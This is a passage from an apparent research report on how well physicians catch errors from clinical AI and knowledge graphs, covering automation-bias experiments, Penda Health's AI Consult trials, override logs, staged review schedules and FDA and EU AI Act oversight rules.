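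The trial shows only that physicians are still vulnerable to automation bias after training. Every participant had taken the course, so without an untrained group for comparison, the trial doesn't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference.

Clinicians can be worse at detecting errors that are spread through a text. Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study of junior clinicians who read medical information written by GPT-4o. They caught 15.8% of the false statements it had made up (hallucinations), and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

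Adding readers would help only modestly. If each junior clinician independently caught 15.8% of the errors, two would catch 29%, and it would take 14 to catch 90%. But an error that sounds plausible to one clinician probably sounds plausible to the next, so even more than 14 would be needed. Physicians who are more senior might do better.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians might also discover an AI's errors gradually, by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 participants recruited online as practising doctors.

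The 105 physicians in the first analysis had 13 years of experience on average. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

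The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.91, or 0.91 standard deviations). At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

The table shows how the labels appeared to confirm themselves. Its recovery figures are calculated from the treatment rates and the fixed chances of recovery.

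| AI label | Treated, out of 30 | Expected to recover, out of 30 | Average effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 26.8 | 19.4 (65%) | 69.5 |
| Less sensitive | 16.7 | 14.4 (48%) | 51 |

More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, but only because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared just the treated patients would have seen the same recovery rate of about 70% in both groups. In the "highly sensitive" group, a typical physician left only about three patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Physicians overrated the drug in this group. In the other group, they treated just over half the patients, and their average rating of the drug was almost exactly right.

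In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone. The physicians did not realise this and still generally trusted the labels.

Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI or considered this system reliable to follow the labels more closely. They found no statistically significant evidence of this in the first experiment's treatment decisions. A hospital therefore can't assume that its more sceptical physicians will find the errors.

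The physicians had no medical information besides the labels, so it was reasonable for them to follow the labels at first. Real patients have symptoms and test results that might raise doubts. On the other hand, these physicians learned every outcome immediately, whereas in practice they may wait months or never find out. If a graph contained a false triple about which patients respond to a drug, physicians who followed it would rarely give the drug to the patients whose responses could prove it wrong.

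### Testing ways to reduce over-reliance

One proposed remedy is for physicians to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. DiagLink's delayed version, which partly tests this, took two extra minutes per case and led to one more correct first diagnosis, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhou and colleagues also don't say whether physicians had to settle on a diagnosis before confirming that they wanted to see the suggestions.

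The ALLIANCE physicians gave a diagnosis before using Prof. Valmed, and the team still found over-reliance, so judging first is not enough by itself to prevent it. Judging first may have reduced over-reliance, but that effect can't be measured because no group in the trial saw the tool's answer first.

Showing the evidence, another common proposal, gave little protection in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Clinical training sharply reduced the effect of persuasive but wrong explanations but did not eliminate it.

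Evidence is more useful if physicians can check it. Ashoo divides checking into three steps: confirming that the source exists and contains the claim, that the AI has interpreted it correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. A graph with good provenance makes the first step quick, because the physician can go from a triple to its source. The other two still require reading and judgement, and few physicians have time for that during a consultation. A physician would catch Prof. Valmed's unrelated citations at the first step, but only by opening them.

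Software can also display how uncertain its recommendations are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six vignettes with recommendations from an LLM. According to the registration on Syfrah, one group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The aim was to make physicians more careful with the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

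Such a signal can help only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. But in the small example from the first section, the false triple raised the score for type 2 diabetes, so a signal based on that score would have shown more confidence in the wrong diagnosis. The West London tool used a simpler safeguard and told clinicians when the graph didn't contain the information. The paper reports that this increased their trust. This safeguard helps when a fact is missing, but the tool would still present a false fact as knowledge.

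Warnings are easier to add than any of these. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a simulated task in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they adopted. As in the work by Vinas and colleagues, the diseases were invented, so participants could not draw on medical knowledge. It is uncertain how long a warning would remain effective for a physician who sees it on every screen.

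### From vignettes to patients

Vignette experiments provide good evidence of cause and effect. If physicians randomly assigned incorrect suggestions do worse than those assigned correct ones, the suggestions are very probably the reason. Researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on real patients.

These experiments are poor evidence of how often physicians miss errors in practice. A vignette usually contains the relevant facts in a few paragraphs, whereas a physician in a clinic has to find them. Several clinicians in the West London study said the sessions felt like an exam, and that this made them forget routine questions and tests. Real patients can also come back, so a physician who misses a diagnosis may correct it when the test results arrive.

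Planted errors are also far more common than real errors should be. Physicians who see several errors in six cases may become suspicious and catch more of them, but they may stop looking if a tool is wrong only once in 200 cases. The 14-point loss in Qazi and colleagues' trial therefore can't be applied directly to a hospital. Trials with real patients avoid these problems, and one in Swiss emergency departments led to a University of Bern press release titled *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*.

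### No planted errors in a graph

None of these experiments introduced errors into a knowledge graph. Jabbour and colleagues biased an image model, Qazi and colleagues changed an LLM's suggestions, and Vinas and colleagues used false labels. The DiagLink and West London studies used graphs, but their researchers did not add false triples to them.

This gap matters because an error in the graph may be harder to catch than one in an LLM's text. A physician who doubts an LLM's suggestion can check it against the graph. If the error came from the graph, the physician will find the same false fact there, and software like DiagLink may show an expert's name and a recent review date beside it.

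Researchers could test how a false triple affects physicians' diagnoses by using two copies of the same knowledge graph. They would add "type 2 diabetes, causes, loss of appetite" to one copy, randomly assign each physician to a copy, and give every physician the same case of a patient with Addison's disease. They would record how many physicians chose the wrong diagnosis. They would also record how many reported the false triple, because rejecting a suggestion doesn't correct the graph.

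The study would have to be much larger than DiagLink's, which had 12 independent judgements for each version of the software. If the false triple reduced accuracy from 90% to 76%, as the planted errors did in Qazi and colleagues' trial, researchers would need about 110 such judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

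## Physician oversight after a system enters use

In routine care, clinicians' rejections of AI suggestions could guide corrections to the software or the graph. There is little published evidence on how often hospitals use these rejections this way.

### Unreported and absent oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". The result supports only the weaker claim that the studies reported no such mechanism, because a team can monitor its software without describing the monitoring in a paper. For example, an article about a model's accuracy may leave out the hospital committee that handles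 complaints about the model.

Twelve studies are also too few to show that such oversight is rare. Even if they covered a random sample of deployments and reported every oversight mechanism in use, the result would be compatible with 22% of all deployments having such a mechanism.

Some hospitals continue clinician review after launch. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found 18 studies of how clinical AI performs, or how institutions oversee it, after development. In a 2023 project by Thomas and colleagues, consultants read cases a second time after the software had processed them. Staff also tracked patients who came back, investigated the causes of errors and compared software versions. Rohren and colleagues (2025) linked variation in false positives to scanner manufacturers and image artifacts, and recorded a probable case of automation bias. El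 Arab and colleagues consider the direct evidence limited. Most of it comes from high-income countries, and radiology is overrepresented. They did not systematically search vendors' documents or hospitals' monitoring reports, which could describe oversight not published in journals.

The count also depends on what a reviewer accepts as oversight. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, did not count a physician accepting or rejecting a single output, because that does not evaluate the model. They found 39 sources that described monitoring methods, and 9 of those sources reported that a hospital had tested or adopted the method. They excluded two other sources because neither the publications nor the researchers behind them gave enough detail about the method. They also excluded software built directly from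 expert knowledge, so a graph written by hand, like INTERNIST-1's, would not have qualified.

*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), by researchers in Australia, reviews studies of systems that clinicians can adjust after launch. Of 3,012 distinct records, only 15 studies fit the researchers' definition. This count can't be used to estimate the share of hospitals that use such systems.

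Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey of hospitals that found about a quarter were using AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Hospitals may still have done partial checks.

### Before-and-after evidence from BMJ Best Practice

Few AI tools have evidence of their effect on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device that US regulators had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been assessed on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Sautmann and Schwartz, 2026) notes that evaluations of LLMs are typically retrospective.

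An older approach is to compare a hospital with its own past. BMJ cites a 2020 study of this kind by Tao, Zhang and colleagues, who examined diagnostic support integrated with BMJ Best Practice. They used an interrupted time series, in which researchers measure an outcome repeatedly before and after a launch. A common version fits the equation

outcome = a + b × (month) + c × (1 after launch, 0 before) + d × (months since launch)

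Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is any sudden change at launch, and d is any change in the trend. This is better than comparing two averages, which would make the software look effective if the outcome was already improving.

The equation can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If a hospital introduced the software in the same month as new rules for recording diagnoses, c would combine both effects. A change in the mix of patients could also affect c. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the hospital with a similar one that did not get the software, or by randomly assigning the software to clinicians.

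### Two studies at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, did the latter. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an LLM (GPT-4o, now an old model) to check a clinician's notes during the visit, and the clinician then decides whether its feedback is correct. The prompt contains a summary of clinical guidelines, and the published design has no knowledge graph.

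AI Consult shows a green tick when it finds no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician can ignore the yellow bell. The red alert appears as a pop-up and has to be acknowledged by the clinician, who may still leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines the rollout to about half of Penda's clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes.

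| | Rollout study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,347 patients in the main analysis |
| Encouragement to act on alerts | Coaching and personal scores from March | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Errors visible in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
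| Result with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% failed, compared with 2.0% without it |

In the rollout study, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates are high, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment).

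Several things besides better decisions could have contributed to the improvement. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a rater may judge a well-documented diagnosis more favourably even if the patient's care was the same. Clinicians with the tool also received coaching. In the first month, before the coaching began, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Penda also made the software faster in the meantime. The later improvement is therefore best attributed to the tool, the technical fixes and the coaching together. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

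Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

The later trial measured outcomes more thoroughly, with experts deciding whether each patient's treatment had failed. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The results differ partly because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

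The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a small one possible. Only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement, and many infections get better whatever the clinician writes in the notes. Experts again rated the notes as better with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high.

The tool may also have influenced clinicians in the comparison group, which would make the two groups more alike. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas. The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, so some clinicians without the tool may already have learned from it.

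### When clinicians ignore good advice

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a suggestion or alert. Overrides seem useful for correcting a system. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* gives the example of software that recommends wrong drug doses. Clinicians override the doses, the hospital logs their corrections, and developers use the log to retrain the model. This works if clinicians override advice because it is wrong.

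At Penda, they mostly had other reasons. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses.

| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the advice safe and appropriate in at least 150 of the 232 rejections (65%), even assuming that clinicians rejected every piece of advice rated neutral or worse. Treating each rejection as proof of an error would therefore have been wrong most of the time.

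A log of overrides would also omit most poor decisions. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times. In at least 484 of the unjustified responses, therefore, clinicians followed the advice partly or fully.

Ignoring an alert is not necessarily a mistake either. In the rollout study, Korom and colleagues compared the final colour of each alert with the physicians' ratings. The raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis alert was still red at the end, compared with 21% where it was green. More than half of the visits left in red therefore had no diagnostic error that the raters could find. For alerts about tests, error rates were similar, at 29% of red visits and 31% of green ones.

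### How overrides could delete a true fact

In an example with invented numbers, a clinic's software shows 100 alerts based on the true triple "amiodarone, requires monitoring with, thyroid test", and clinicians override 60 of them.

| Reason for the override | Number | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Another clinic has already done the test | 22 | The patient's record |
| The clinic can't do the test that day | 18 | Access to the laboratory |
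| The clinician is busy and plans to order it later | 12 | The timing of the alert |
| The patient no longer takes amiodarone | 7 | The medication list |
| The clinician considers the test unnecessary | 1 | Possibly the graph, if the evidence agrees |

A program that deleted every triple with an override rate above 50% would delete this one. The alerts and overrides would then stop, leaving no sign of a mistake. A missing thyroid alert can go unnoticed for years, as the failures at the Brigham showed.

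The same program would keep many false triples. For example, clinicians would rarely override suggestions based on "type 2 diabetes, causes, loss of appetite", because the diagnosis that triple supports is often plausible and sometimes correct.

More data would not solve this. Suppose 5% of a graph's triples are false, and clinicians reject 60% of the alerts based on false triples and 23% of those based on true ones, roughly the rate at Penda. Then only 12% of rejections concern a false triple. A thousand rejections of one alert would give a precise override rate but would not explain it. For example, clinicians at a clinic with no laboratory will override the thyroid alert every time, even if the triple behind it is true.

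In early tests at Penda, AI Consult showed red alerts whenever parts of a patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues considered these requests for more history reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too large a change in how clinicians wrote their notes, so Penda raised the threshold for a red alert. A graph team could do the same by storing a triple separately from the rule that decides when to interrupt someone with it. If clinicians lost patience with the alerts, the team could then adjust the rule without changing the medical fact.

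Timing caused other overrides. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the alert came too late to change the prescription. Penda had also tried running the check only when the patient moved to another room. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

Outcomes can be similarly misleading. El Arab and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues (2025) showing that a successful model can appear to get worse because clinicians act on its warnings and prevent the events it predicted. Suppose a graph correctly links two drugs to dangerous bleeding, and clinicians stop prescribing them together. Few patients then bleed, and a program that learns from the hospital's records could classify the warning as false.

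Pressure to comply makes overrides even harder to interpret. Penda measured how many visits ended with an alert still red, gave clinicians their own rates and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software ran without showing its alerts. Most of the alerts Penda reviewed were of high quality, so the drop probably improved care. But a clinician who correctly left a wrong alert red would have received a worse score. A hospital that uses overrides to find errors in a graph needs clinicians to feel free to override alerts.

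*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* proposes letting clinicians correct a result by adjusting the output, the input or selected settings inside the model, without retraining it. Adjusting only the output protects the current patient and leaves the graph unchanged, so it is the right default when the reason for an override is unknown. The software could then ask for that reason and send a triple to the graph's editors only when a clinician says the medical fact is wrong. The editors would still check the evidence, as Myers did before changing an entry in INTERNIST-1. These proposals have not been tested on graphs.

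### Workload

Reviewing every override at Penda could require more than three full-time reviewers. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If every clinician had AI Consult and 20% of visits ended with a red alert, there would be 80,000 visits to examine, which would take about 6,700 hours at five minutes each. A random sample of 1,000 of those visits would take about 83 hours and, if the reviewers judged well, would estimate the share of justified overrides to within about 3 percentage points.

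Clinicians spent little extra time on visits with AI Consult. In the later trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although a statistical test suggested that visits with the tool were slightly longer. To keep the burden low, Penda chose a fast model over slower ones that reason for longer, and brought the average response time below three seconds. During testing, it also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished writing.

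Short visits don't prove that clinicians had time to check the advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that having a person in the loop is not enough when that person can't reliably detect errors, lacks time to question the output or receives too many recommendations. A clinical officer has to judge an alert while the patient waits, whereas an expert panel can take its time.

Clinicians who find an error may not know what to do next. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an AI's output, while the experts focused more on technical details and performance figures. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported limited legal and organisational support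 for responding to errors. The sample is too small to represent Dutch clinicians in general, but these accounts suggest one reason errors might go unreported.

### Loss of skill

Oversight also depends on clinicians keeping the skills to notice errors. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance on AI could erode those skills. They cite a 2025 observational study at several centres by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

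Measuring such a loss requires testing clinicians without AI, both before and after they have used it. This comparison has the same weakness as an interrupted time series. If the cases doctors handle without AI become easier or harder after its introduction, their results can change even though their skills have not. Looking for abnormal tissue on a screen during colonoscopy may also depend on different habits from reasoning about a list of diagnoses.

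Penda's data suggest that clinicians can also learn from an AI. During the rollout study, the share of visits in the AI group whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues attribute this to clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Because these clinicians still had the tool, the figures don't show how they would have performed if Penda had switched it off.

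A physician who learned a fact from the knowledge graph can't provide an independent check on it. If the fact later becomes outdated, the graph and the physician's memory will be wrong in the same way.

### Utah's schedule for reducing review

A hospital can save reviewers' time by checking all of a system's output at first and less of it later. Utah is trying this in a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

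| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

A physician can stop a wrong prescription in the first stage. In the second, the patient may already have started the treatment, and in the third, most wrong prescriptions will never reach a reviewer.

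The calculation for samples without errors gives an upper limit on the error rate of 3% after 100 correct prescriptions in a row, and 0.6% after 500. If the physicians caught only half of the errors, those limits would double. Error rates this high might be acceptable for skin creams but not for drugs that can kill. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the intensity of review to the risk. It suggests that checking afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand.

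The size of the weekly sample determines how quickly physicians can notice a new problem. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them at random, and a change to the software makes 1% of prescriptions wrong. The physician would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one wrong prescription. By then the AI would have written about 30 of them.

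A schedule based only on the number of patients handles drift poorly, because guidelines, drug codes and software keep changing after the 500th patient, when physicians are checking the least. For a knowledge graph, the count could restart, at least for affected patients, whenever editors change a treatment or developers replace the language model.

Teams can also test a change before it affects any patient by running a silent trial, in which the software processes real patients' records but clinicians don't see the results. El Arab and colleagues describe one by Kwong and colleagues (2022), in which a model performed markedly worse when it first ran on new patients. A graph team could silently run each new version alongside the old one and ask physicians to review only the cases in which the two versions rank different diagnoses first. This would focus their time on the effects of the change,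 but it would not reveal errors that both versions share.

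## Rules that rely on physician review, and the objections to them

In the United States, some diagnostic software can go on sale without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it lets physicians check the reasons for its recommendations. The European Union (EU) will require developers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. Both sets of rules rely partly on clinicians to catch errors, but in experiments clinicians often miss them.

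### The US test of independent review

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress narrowed the legal definition of a device. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it works from medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. The developer must also intend the software to let professionals "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

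This wording concerns the software's purpose. It doesn't require physicians to review anything, or developers to measure how often physicians do. A tool could apparently qualify even if most users accepted its suggestions without opening a single source.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under regulation after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

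*Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the test. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the test in other ways. The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, how they built and tested it, and the data behind it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant details and flag missing or unexpected inputs.

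Software for urgent decisions fails the test because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define when a decision is "time critical". A ranked list of diagnoses might qualify for the exemption in an outpatient clinic but not in an emergency department.

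A tool like DiagLink resembles one of the FDA's examples, in which software suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a professional to review and finalise. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software even when it gives only one diagnosis, provided the alternatives are very unlikely and the software meets the other criteria.

### What a graph would have to show

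Two of the FDA's examples show how much evidence a physician needs. A tool that recommends treatments for kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient meets their criteria and reports missing data. A tool that ranks depression treatments fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

By analogy, a graph-based tool would have to link each suggestion to the triples behind it, and each triple to a source the physician can open. The table applies the FDA's recommendations and examples to a graph.

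| Information for the physician | How a graph-based tool could show it | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines with their date or version | The edition and passage behind each triple | Advice from a guideline that a newer one has replaced |
| How the software applied its logic to the patient | The triples that put each diagnosis on the list | A side effect of metformin recorded as a symptom of diabetes |
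| Missing or unexpected inputs | Symptoms that matched no node | A symptom the software dropped after a code change |
| The strength of each study | Its size and design, alongside any opposing studies | A treatment that a large trial has refuted |

Few published designs provide all this. DiagLink records who reviewed a fact, but that doesn't show the fact is true. MedKGent can't record that a trial found no effect, and the hepatology graph merges conflicting guidelines.

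In a footnote to an example about prescription drugs, the FDA advises developers to keep information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to find the current version. It sets no deadline for updates.

The guidance doesn't mention knowledge graphs, so it is unclear how the FDA would treat triples that a language model extracts. The FDA interprets "medical information" to cover peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and information that is "similarly independently verified and validated". A triple from a peer-reviewed abstract might qualify because the abstract does, or it might need separate verification because the model could have extracted it incorrectly.

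Language models also make the ranking harder to explain. Provenance can show which facts DiagLink's model received but not how much weight it gave them. One of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because users can't see which variables most influenced its recommendations.

### When an update becomes a new product

A developer of exempt software can update it without an FDA submission, as long as it still meets the criteria for exemption. Correcting a treatment recommendation would normally keep the software exempt, but an added sepsis alarm would count as a device.

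The developer of software that is a device can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the plan lists a change and the developer follows the plan's methods exactly, the developer only has to document the change internally, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Otherwise, the developer must assess the change under the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices.

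Graph-based tools, including those with hand-written graphs, can probably use these plans. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA widened the guidance from machine learning to AI in general. The agency defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

Suppose a plan lets editors add, correct or retire treatment facts when a named guideline changes. The plan requires two specialists to approve each edit and a test on stored cases to show no loss of accuracy. Editors could then retire facts about a withdrawn drug without a new submission. If only one specialist approved the edit, it would fall outside the plan even if it was medically correct.

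Extending the graph from adults to children would probably also fall outside the plan. StarFish Medical describes a similar limit in the FDA's example of software that monitors patients in intensive care. In that example, the approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can also predict instability earlier, but the manufacturer needs a new submission before claiming that it does.

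It is less clear what happens to a routine edit when the developer has no plan. The number of triples changed would be a poor guide to the edit's importance, since one false triple reversed the ranking in the small diabetes example. Developers could measure the edit's effect by running the old and new graphs on the same cases, but they would still need a rule for how large a difference requires a submission.

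### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. The Act can also cover hand-written knowledge graphs, because its list of AI technologies for these assessments includes expert and knowledge-based systems.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

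- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The developer can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to carry out. As in the US test, the physician has no explicit duty to check every suggestion. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest standard, because physicians trained in AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

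Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies while a system is in use, so it mainly concerns clinician oversight. Monitoring for faults could extend to the graph, for example by listing drug codes that match no node. But the article sets no schedule for reviewing the graph's facts and doesn't require a second reviewer for a triple or a diagnosis. It requires two people only for remote biometric identification, where both must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

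These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

The requirements for medical software may change before then. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where developers can skip parts of the Act, including parts of Article 14, because other EU product law protects people at least as well. Until it does, developers can't be sure how much of Article 14 will apply to medical devices.

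The treatment of older products is also unsettled. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Neither this rule nor the regulation's explanation of it addresses new medical content. A developer could postpone compliance by leaving outdated facts in place if a large graph update counted as a significant design change, or could replace most of the graph and keep the exemption if updates never counted.

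Regulators must also decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. For a graph-based tool, a checklist could confirm that the screen has an override button and links to sources, but measuring how many false triples physicians notice would require an experiment.

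### Can physicians do this checking?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The endocrinologist can accept the warning, which could lead to unnecessary and harmful care, or reject it, which means extra documentation and possible liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

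This argument applies well to the US exemption, because the physician's opportunity to check the software replaces FDA review before sale. It applies less well to Article 14, which requires the developer to make oversight possible.

A physician using an outdated graph can be less able to catch an error than the endocrinologist, who had examined the patient and had reason to disagree. If a graph recommends a withdrawn drug, nothing about the patient will reveal the error, and the tool may display a genuine guideline that supports the recommendation. The physician has to know about the withdrawal already or look it up.

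Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, reports that a *Lancet* viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues criticizes human oversight of medical AI more broadly, calling it more symbolic than substantive. They say that clinicians lack the time to question AI output, and that AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale that a single reviewer can't see. For example, if a graph's facts about a drug came from trials with few older patients, a physician might attribute each older patient's poor response to individual circumstances. Someone comparing results across hundreds of patients would be more likely to notice the pattern.

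Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems. They also want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy these systems. Community oversight could expose harm that individual physicians miss, but correcting a triple would still require medical expertise.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen agree that a clinician's presence isn't enough, but think oversight can work if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its output, and have the authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for these conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their commentary, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

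Time is the hardest of these to provide. Suppose a tool suggests three diagnoses, each supported by five triples, and checking one triple against its source takes two minutes. A full check would take 30 minutes, nearly three times the median consultation at Penda. If the same three diagnoses came up for 1,000 patients, physicians would spend 500 hours repeating checks that a graph team could do once in half an hour. The team would have to repeat its check only when the evidence changed.

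The ability to intervene would have to cover the graph as well as individual suggestions, so a hospital would need a way for physicians to report a suspect triple and an editor with authority to withdraw it.

### Limited roles or continued responsibility

The legal scholar Nicholson Price doubts that more support for physicians will be enough in the long run. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) argues that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects modern medical technology and practice. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited roles for now. For example, a physician using a graph-based tool might confirm the patient's symptoms and current drugs without being expected to verify the pharmacology behind each suggestion.

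Price wants regulators to later test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight, so that clinics with little medical expertise can use them. Experts would check random samples after launch, much as physicians do in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot.

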